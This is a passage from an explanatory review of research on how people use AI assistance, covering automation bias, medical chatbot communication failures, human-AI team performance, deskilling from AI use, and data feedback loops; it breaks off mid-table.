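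The best result comes from a confidence display. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases with ChatGPT recommendations to 72 physicians who had AI training. In three cases, the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, averaged from the ratings of three language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

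That is a useful gain from a simple measure, though the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light is also a second automated aid, and it works as long as the three rating models detect the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations. They may detect inserted errors more easily than ChatGPT's own errors, which other models may also make. A green light on a wrong recommendation could do more harm than no light, because it would give a physician another reason not to check.

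Making users answer before they see the advice is meant to stop the system's answer from becoming their starting point. Zhang's students answered each question first and then decided whether to change their response, but they still didn't give correct advice significantly more weight than wrong advice. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show whether the order helped. If people cling to their own opinions as Zonca describes, requiring a first answer could also lead them to reject more good advice. The method may be most useful against omission errors, which the other remedies do little to prevent. A radiologist who has searched the whole image before the AI's marks appear cannot have skipped an area because it was unmarked. But this requires a full human reading of every image, which takes up much of the time the hospital bought the system to save.

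## Communication failures: why a capable model can leave its user no better off

People can avoid overtrusting a system and still get nothing useful from it. Suppose a man wakes at night with a pain under his ribs and asks a chatbot about it. He has to describe the pain, the chatbot has to draw the right conclusion from that, and he has to recognise the conclusion and act on it. If he forgets to mention that the pain comes after fatty meals, the chatbot may suggest indigestion. If it lists gallstones third out of four possibilities, he may settle on one of the others.

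Leaving aside cases in which he works out the answer by himself, the chance that the exchange ends well is

d × m × a

where d is the chance that the user conveys the facts that matter, m is the chance that the model then states the right conclusion, and a is the chance that the user then acts on it. Because these chances multiply, modest losses at each step can ruin the result. If d is 80%, m is 95% and a is 60%, only 46% of exchanges end well. A perfect model would raise that to 48%, while advice clear enough to raise a to 80% would bring it to 61%.

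### An experiment with 1,298 people

The best evidence on these losses comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in medical scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a very severe headache at the cinema. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants chose an action and named the conditions they thought relevant.

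The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 answers.

People using the models did worse at naming relevant conditions than either the models alone or the control group. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were significantly higher, at 1.76 times those of the people using the models, which puts its rate at no more than about 48%.

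The models were less accurate at choosing an action; on their own, they chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Their users did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

### Where the right answers got lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which helps to locate the losses.

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Users named one in their final answer |
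|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

Averaged over the three models, about 5 of every 100 cases fail because the model can't name a relevant condition even with all the facts. Another 26 fail during the conversation, and at least 34 more fail between the conversation and the user's final answer. If a new model always named a relevant condition when given all the facts, but the same proportion of cases still failed at each later stage, its users' success rate would rise from 34.5% to only about 36%. A new model could help more if it also reduced those later failures, for instance by asking better questions.

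To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 randomly chosen conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes how a user with the gallstones scenario left out details of where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, and the model suggested indigestion.

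Two GPT-4o users with the headache scenario described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. The missing detail mattered because sudden onset is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, and a doctor would have asked about it. Bean and colleagues, however, treat this as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages.

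The models also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some users got the conversation back on track after an error, so laypeople can sometimes make up for a model's mistakes.

Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users had trouble picking it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if users had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Most users probably had little basis for choosing among the suggestions.

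The fall from 94.9% to under 34.5% somewhat exaggerates the loss. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list was more likely to count as correct. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The choice of action avoids this problem because everyone had to pick a single option, and the loss on that measure was at least 12 percentage points. The comparison with the control group is also fairer, since people in every group answered the same question.

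### What exams and simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues then checked whether simpler tests would have predicted the failures. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with the users' results for each scenario. The two were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

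The researchers also repeated the experiment with simulated users, instructing GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57.3%, well above the results for real people. Their results also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

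If real users' success rose point for point with simulated patients' success, a line fitted through the scenarios would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, but their margins of error all exclude 1.

The simulation would still have shown a developer that conversation reduces accuracy, but not by how much or in which scenarios. The models' success at naming conditions fell from 94.9% with the full scenario to 60.7% with simulated patients. The experiment doesn't settle whether exam scores rank models correctly by usefulness, because three models are too few. Command R+ did worst with the full scenarios but mentioned relevant conditions most often in conversation, though the margins of error overlap.

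### Would newer models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with models from 2026. The participants also weren't ill, so they felt no fear or urgency, and they worked from a written description instead of their own symptoms. The conditions were common and many people may recognise them, and a control group without access to a good public health website might have done worse.

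*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested how three models responded to vague opening messages in July 2026. In one case, a patient who thinks he has food poisoning has actually skipped his insulin, which can be an emergency. None of the models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. Across four cases, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question in 9 of 12 conversations. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to none of 12, although the models still didn't reliably ask for the decisive fact. The study is small and had no human users, but it suggests that newer models still often answer too soon and that developers can change this with little effort.

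A better interview does improve diagnosis with real people. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes an experiment in the Fitbit app that randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five AI agents. Agents that conducted a dedicated symptom interview before giving a diagnosis were substantially more accurate than agents that let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. Accuracy was judged by comparing the agent's diagnosis with what users later reported hearing from a clinician. This measure doesn't show whether users understood the agent's diagnosis or acted sensibly on it.

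A chatbot's questions help only if users notice them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that only one of ten participants directly answered a chatbot's questions when they came in the middle or at the end of long replies. One participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then put the questions in a separate column from the answer and trained the chatbot to ask them consistently. In a randomised comparison with 130 people, users gave the new chatbot more clarifying information and rated it as more helpful than an ordinary one. They were neutral about which they would use in future, and the researchers did not measure whether the advice was right.

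Models can also lose accuracy when facts arrive a few at a time. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports average performance of 90% when models received a whole task at once and 65% when the same information arrived over several messages. Once the models made a mistake, they tended not to recover. So d and m in the formula aren't independent, because a user who eventually supplies every fact may still get a worse answer than one who supplies them all at the start. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports that even frontier models still have this weakness. Its training method restored several small models to between 92% and 100% of their single-message performance, which suggests the weakness can be fixed.

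Doctors may still be better than language models at interviewing patients in difficult cases. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), resident physicians and language models questioned the same simulated patients about 60 hard cases. The physicians diagnosed 48% of the cases correctly, compared with 27% for the models, and needed 40% fewer turns.

A model can also misjudge urgency when it has the facts. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* evaluates OpenAI's consumer health tool, which launched in January 2026. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. A worried patient may well include such remarks, so a complete description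 can still distort the advice.

### Doctors with the same tool

Medical training doesn't remove the problem. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only the usual sources. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored each physician's candidate diagnoses, reasons and next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance.

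The model-alone figure comes from only three runs through the cases, using a prompt the researchers had refined beforehand. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and more than a quarter of them had used such a model at most once. The gap may therefore come partly from how they put their questions and partly from how they handled the answers, and the trial can't separate these two effects.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) used the same cases and scoring to test a different way of working. Its 70 clinicians pasted the whole case into a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the model's analysis first, while the other wrote down its own answers before consulting the model. The system also summarized where clinician and model agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the analysis first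 scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their initial answers and 82% after consulting the model. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with its help.

This is encouraging evidence that a better workflow can recover most of the lost benefit, but it is less clear which part of the workflow produced the improvement. Pasting in the full case removed the risk of a poor description, which alone might explain much of why the results were better than in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from the first answers of clinicians who later consulted the model, so their gain also includes the effect of a second look. In a real consultation, the doctor has no complete case to paste and must gather the facts first.

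Consulting the model second also had a drawback. When clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with only 3% when the model went first. An analysis that repeats the clinician's diagnoses is less likely to expose a mistake. On the final diagnosis and next steps, consulting the model second raised the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

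Some users gain a lot without an elaborate workflow. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for those without. On one rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, while none of the others were. Like Bean's participants, these students had much less medical knowledge than the model, but they had enough training to recognise relevant findings and medical terms. That may be why they used so much more of the model's knowledge in their answers.

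### When combinations gain and when they lose

The same pattern appears outside medicine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

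People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. People were 55% accurate on the reviews alone and 69% with the AI, and 81% accurate on the birds alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

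Simple arithmetic shows why a stronger AI is harder to improve on. If the AI is right in a share p of cases, and the user corrects a share r of its errors but spoils a share s of its right answers, the combination beats the AI alone only when

(1 − p) × r > p × s

Suppose a user corrects half of an AI's errors. If the AI is 73% accurate, the user and AI together are more accurate than the AI alone as long as the user turns fewer than 18.5% of its right answers into wrong ones. If the AI is 95% accurate, the limit is 2.6%. In Bean's experiment, users lost about half of the relevant conditions that the models mentioned, so even a user who caught every error could not have made up for that loss.

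The type of task also matters. In the 2024 analysis, combinations had a performance loss when people had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27). They had a gain when people created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Studies of generative AI show the same overall pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative systems. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and the experiments differed so much that neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

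People who do worse with an AI's help than the AI does alone aren't necessarily harmed. A hospital that has to leave decisions to doctors benefits from any tool that makes them more accurate, even if the tool would score higher without them. For someone at home with a headache, the comparison that matters is with what he would have done without a chatbot. Bean's participants were no better off by that standard, and they were worse at naming the possible cause.

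Dividing the work may be more promising than having a person and a model both attempt the whole task. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes an AI system that interviewed 100 patients by text before their clinic appointments. It gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, so they did not have to judge the list alone. The list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients received better care.

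## Skill loss: what people can still do when the system is taken away

A doctor who diagnoses better with an AI system may be worse at diagnosing without it a year later. Suppose a hospital's dose-checking system goes down for a day, and three pharmacists let dangerous doses through. The first used to catch such doses but has lost the skill. The second has had the system since her first week and never learned to catch them. The third still knows how, but after months of instant answers she finds a ten-minute calculation too tedious and gives up halfway.

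The lost skill faded because people forget what they seldom use. The younger colleague never learned it because the system did the work she would have learned from. Learning often lasts longer when people have to recall things and correct their own mistakes, even though such practice feels harder. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties". People give up sooner when they have come to expect a task to take less time. A refresher course may bring back a lost skill, but someone who never had it needs full training, and someone who gives up early may only need a reason to persist.

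While the system works, all three pharmacists may look as good as a colleague who could do the job alone. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' usage data, which cover millions of conversations, likewise show what people produce with AI but not what they could do without it. Fan also describes an analysis by Rismanchian and colleagues of 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that a chatbot could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests.

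### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of skill loss is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. She writes that designers automate whatever they can because they consider human operators unreliable. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

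Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. They also build a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results. The operator takes over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual.

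Monitoring doesn't maintain these skills. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Also, if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a given decision is right.

Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so training should also teach general strategies. She ended with the irony that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the most spending on training.

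The argument is strongest where someone has to take over at once. Bainbridge herself says a process that is easy and cheap to stop should shut down. A hospital that can postpone routine scans until its AI system is working again doesn't need radiologists who can match the system unaided, but an emergency department can't postpone its scans.

Her paper gives little data on how fast skills fade. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a real case, which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team published in 2018. A group of accountants had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

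### How to measure a change in the person

To isolate the effect of AI use on skill, researchers need to measure unassisted performance before and after a period of use, and compare the change with that in a similar group without AI. If A₀ and A₁ are the AI users' average unassisted scores before and after, and C₀ and C₁ are the control group's, the effect is

(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

A withdrawal test takes the AI system away and measures how people perform without it. Suppose that over a year, pharmacists who use AI go from 85% to 81% on such a test, while pharmacists who don't use it go from 85% to 87%. The effect is −4 − 2 = −6 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison of the AI users alone would show the four-point drop but leave out the two-point improvement they missed.

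A drop in performance when the system is removed is not enough to show harm. Someone who scored 85% before the system arrived, 95% with it and 85% after losing it has lost a useful tool but no skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around this distinction. It defines "residual human state" as what a person carries forward from a history of AI use, compared with a specified alternative history, which may involve no AI or a different design of the same tool. This state includes competence, judgement, motivation, bias and readiness to rely on AI, which can change in different directions.

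An experiment by Vicente and colleagues shows why one overall accuracy score may not be enough. Medical students practised diagnosis with a simulated AI that was right on most cases but always wrong on one type, and they learned its mistake. Later, without the AI, they got 26% of that type wrong, compared with 1% for students who had practised alone. On the other cases, they made slightly fewer errors than the control group, about 0% against 2%.

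The control group can also change after the experiment ends. In another experiment in the same paper, an AI conversation that corrected people's false beliefs about psychology had a large initial advantage over a neutral AI conversation. After two months, the advantage had shrunk by 15.8 points on a 100-point scale, but about 62% of that came from improvement in the neutral group rather than relapse in the corrected group. Researchers can use the framework to decide what to compare, but not to predict the size of an effect or explain its cause.

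### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of skill loss among professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the standard measure of their performance is the share of procedures in which they find at least one. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it on some days but not others.

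*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before an AI system was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

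The study has no control group of doctors who never had AI, so it measures only A₁ − A₀, and other things changed over the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra workload, not the AI, may have lowered detection. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas, and the researchers did not know the reason for referral in 37% of cases. The two centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

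The detection rate with AI makes the fall harder to interpret. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, also below the earlier 28.4%, though this difference could be chance. In randomised trials, such systems raised detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, detection with AI should have risen above the old level. The patients or the working conditions may have changed, or the doctors may have been searching less carefully even with the system on. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials may instead have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

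Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues gives this some support, since doctors' eyes moved less over the image when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less on days without them, while still knowing how to search. That would be a loss of vigilance, which should be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

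In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, such as viewing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the system is absent or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the system off. In their reply to these and other critics, the Polish team called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials.

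A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
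|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the researchers measured unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore be real but temporary, which would fit a change of habit.

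The Norwegian result does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. The system also did not help them while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have masked a loss. This trial had no separate control group either. Sánchez reviewed the field and found no direct evidence of clinical deskilling apart from the Polish study. The two studies justify watching for a drop in vigilance, but they do not establish that experienced doctors lose the ability to find adenomas.

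### Practising with the answers at hand

More experiments test learning than the loss of existing skills, partly because a student can fail to learn something in an hour, whereas an expert may take years to forget it. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known learning experiment, with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Some classes practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. All the students then took an exam without AI.

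Fan reports that the open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, compared with students who had no AI. The hint-giving tutor raised practice scores by 127% with no detectable loss on the exam. The same underlying model gave different results depending on its instructions, which any developer can change.

A reanalysis by Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues makes the exam loss less certain. The 17% is a relative figure, equal to about 5 points on a 100-point scale. The original study assigned whole classes to each condition, and students in the same class share a teacher and a timetable, so a thousand students provide much less information than a thousand independent cases. The original analysis allowed for this, but its method can understate uncertainty when there are few classes, and the study had only 44. With a stricter method, the confidence interval runs from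 a loss of 12.4 points to a gain of 1.5.

The tutor's benefit is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. Students who used it scored 36 points higher in practice than students without AI, but about the same on the exam. They scored 5 points higher on the exam than students who used the open chatbot, with an interval from −2 to 12. The exam also came only minutes after practice and used similar problems, so it didn't measure what students remembered later. The firmest conclusion is that much better practice scores did not lead to a detectable gain in what students could do alone.

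Lenharo describes a study in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. All the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and half were also prompted to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

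The engineers in this trial were learning a programming library they did not know, so the trial shows a failure to acquire a skill, although people often cite it as evidence of deskilling. According to Fan, the engineers did not save a significant amount of time either. Screen recordings showed that those who handed the work to the assistant tended to learn less than those who engaged with it. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who engaged with the work may also have been more motivated.

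These two experiments tested people almost immediately, but some losses seem to last. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted chatbot access or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

### Giving up sooner

A student who has learned less may still try hard on a test, so Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort separately by letting people skip problems. They recruited 1,222 people for three online experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. One group could ask GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get it just by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

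| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more problems, but in the second experiment the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

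The first experiment exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve at least three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the experiment. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided test at the start, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 points to 6. The control group also had a sidebar that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups saw their screen change.

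Results varied with how people used the AI. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The groups had similar scores at the start, but people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one between randomly assigned groups.

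Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people give up. Once they have seen a machine solve a problem in seconds, doing it themselves feels slower and more tiring than before. They also miss out on struggling with a problem and succeeding, so they don't find out what they are capable of. Lack of practice is a simpler explanation that could account for some of the results. The control group had solved up to a dozen problems unaided and seen corrections of their mistakes, while many in the AI group had not practised at all. They would have found the final problems harder, and that alone could have made them skip more.

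The stakes were also low, since participants received the same pay whatever they did and faced no penalty for skipping. An employee whose patient or client is waiting has much more reason to persist. The experiments also don't show how long the effect lasts or whether it grows with months of use. They provide good evidence that briefly getting easy answers can reduce people's performance immediately afterward, and weaker evidence that it changes their willingness to work. Both effects are separate from emotional dependence, in which people come to need a chatbot's company.

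### When people learn from the system

AI help can also leave people more capable. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students studied with or without AI and then took a supervised test without it. One study session raised the scores of students without AI by 1.02 standard deviations, and access to AI added about a quarter of that. The gain from AI was still 0.24 standard deviations after excluding students who broke the test rules, and a smaller gain remained after a week. Fan, who attributes the trial to Contractor and Reyes, reports that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts, and that those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the AI.

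Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that when an AI assistant had an outage, customer-support agents kept what they had learned from it. Outages are a useful test because the agents don't choose when they happen. Support work may also be well suited to learning from AI, since agents see good answers to common questions every day and can remember them. The agents also kept some of their practice, because they still had to deal with the customer.

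Whether people learn seems to depend on how much of the thinking they do themselves. Fan describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised responding with empathy. An AI assessed their attempts and guided them but never did the task for them. Their skill improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a very large effect.

Written hints can help people learn even without a conversation. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested hints for mathematics problems on 274 people. People who got ChatGPT's hints improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no hints. The difference between ChatGPT's hints and those written by human tutors could be due to chance.

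A tutor can also give too little help. In a semester-long trial with 329 students, also cited by Fan, some students received direct feedback on what to change, while others received only questions meant to make them reflect. Students given direct feedback had about three times the odds of revising their work, and a mixture of the two worked better than either alone. Beginners who don't know what is wrong with their work can't do much when they are only asked to reflect on it. A good tutor therefore has to give beginners more help and withdraw it as they improve, which is harder to build than a chatbot that refuses to give answers.

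Different kinds of people may also choose helpful and harmful ways of using AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-style practice were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had competed in elite contests. One possible reason is that those contests forbid AI, so people who let it replace their practice don't qualify.

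The same problem affects studies that compare people who ask for help with people who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker solvers probably ask for more help, so the AI may not have caused the difference. Fan notes that researchers have randomly assigned types of interface but not the share of the thinking that people do. The hypothesis that this share determines the result is therefore well supported but unproven.

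### The calculator objection

Most people have become worse at long division since calculators arrived, and few of them regret it. By the same reasoning, someone who has a good AI system nearly all the time need not worry about being worse without it. Suppose that the system adds 10 percentage points to a pharmacist's accuracy when it is present, and that her loss of skill costs her 6 points when it is absent, both compared with never having had it. If it is absent in a share f of her cases, her average accuracy changes by

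10 × (1 − f) − 6 × f

This is negative only if f is greater than 10/16, or 62.5%. If the system is absent in 1% of cases, she does 9.84 points better on average. If the loss of skill were twice as large, at 12 points, she would do worse overall only if the system were absent in more than 45% of cases.

The objection refutes the claim that skill loss makes people perform worse on average. Skill loss can still be harmful, because AI systems are wrong more often than calculators are. People need their skill to catch those errors on ordinary days, as well as to work during outages.

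Suppose the pharmacist would be right in 87% of cases if she had never used the system. The system is right in 94%. At first she catches half of its errors without spoiling any correct answers, so together they are right in 97%, which gives the gain of 10 points. If she then loses skill and catches only a quarter of the errors, they are right in 95.5%. Her loss of skill lowers accuracy by 1.5 points when the system is present and by 6 points when it is absent. If the system is absent in 1% of cases, the errors she no longer catches account for about 25 times as much of the total loss as outages do.

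She is still much better off with the system than without it, so these numbers support keeping up her skill rather than removing the system. If she did some of her cases with the system off, each of those cases would be 10 points less accurate, but she would avoid losing 1.5 points on the rest. If this practice preserved her skill completely, it would raise her overall accuracy as long as it took up less than 15% of her cases, ignoring outages. Practising on old prescriptions with known answers would take time but put no patients at risk.

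Averaging also counts all errors as equally serious. In the original example, an error during an outage would have to do 165 times as much harm as an ordinary one for outages in 1% of cases to cancel the everyday benefit. That much harm is unlikely from a brief failure on a quiet afternoon. It is more plausible if a cyberattack disables every system in a region during an emergency, when all the pharmacists are out of practice at once and can't ask one another for help. Bainbridge's point about timing applies here, because the events that take a system away may also make the work harder.

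The case for concern therefore has to rest on people's ability to catch errors and cope with rare, severe failures. None of the studies described here directly measured whether losing skills makes people miss more of an AI system's errors. The closest evidence is the Anthropic trial, in which the engineers who had used AI did especially badly at finding faults in code. Skills that nobody acquired are the hardest to recover in an emergency. If only a hospital's senior pharmacists have learned to check doses by hand, the hospital will have nobody to do it or teach it once they retire.

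## Feedback loops through data: when outputs shape what the system learns next

A dose-checking system that learns from the prescriptions a pharmacist approved also learns from her mistakes. If she once let a wrong dose through, the system's next version is less likely to flag it. She then has less reason to question the dose and approves it more often.

Other loops through data have the same stages. A system makes a prediction, somebody acts on it, and the action changes either the world or the data recorded about it. The developer then trains a new model on the resulting data, and that model makes the next prediction.

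The choice of remedy depends on whether a system has changed the world or only the record of it. A bank that charges a risky-looking borrower more interest makes him more likely to default, so its records are accurate but describe a situation the bank helped to create. An employer that hires only the applicants an algorithm favours doesn't change the others' ability, but its records never show how they would have done. Statistical corrections can often make up for the employer's missing data, but they can't undo the borrower's default.

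*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what the system's decisions affect.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | World or record? |
|---|---|---|---|
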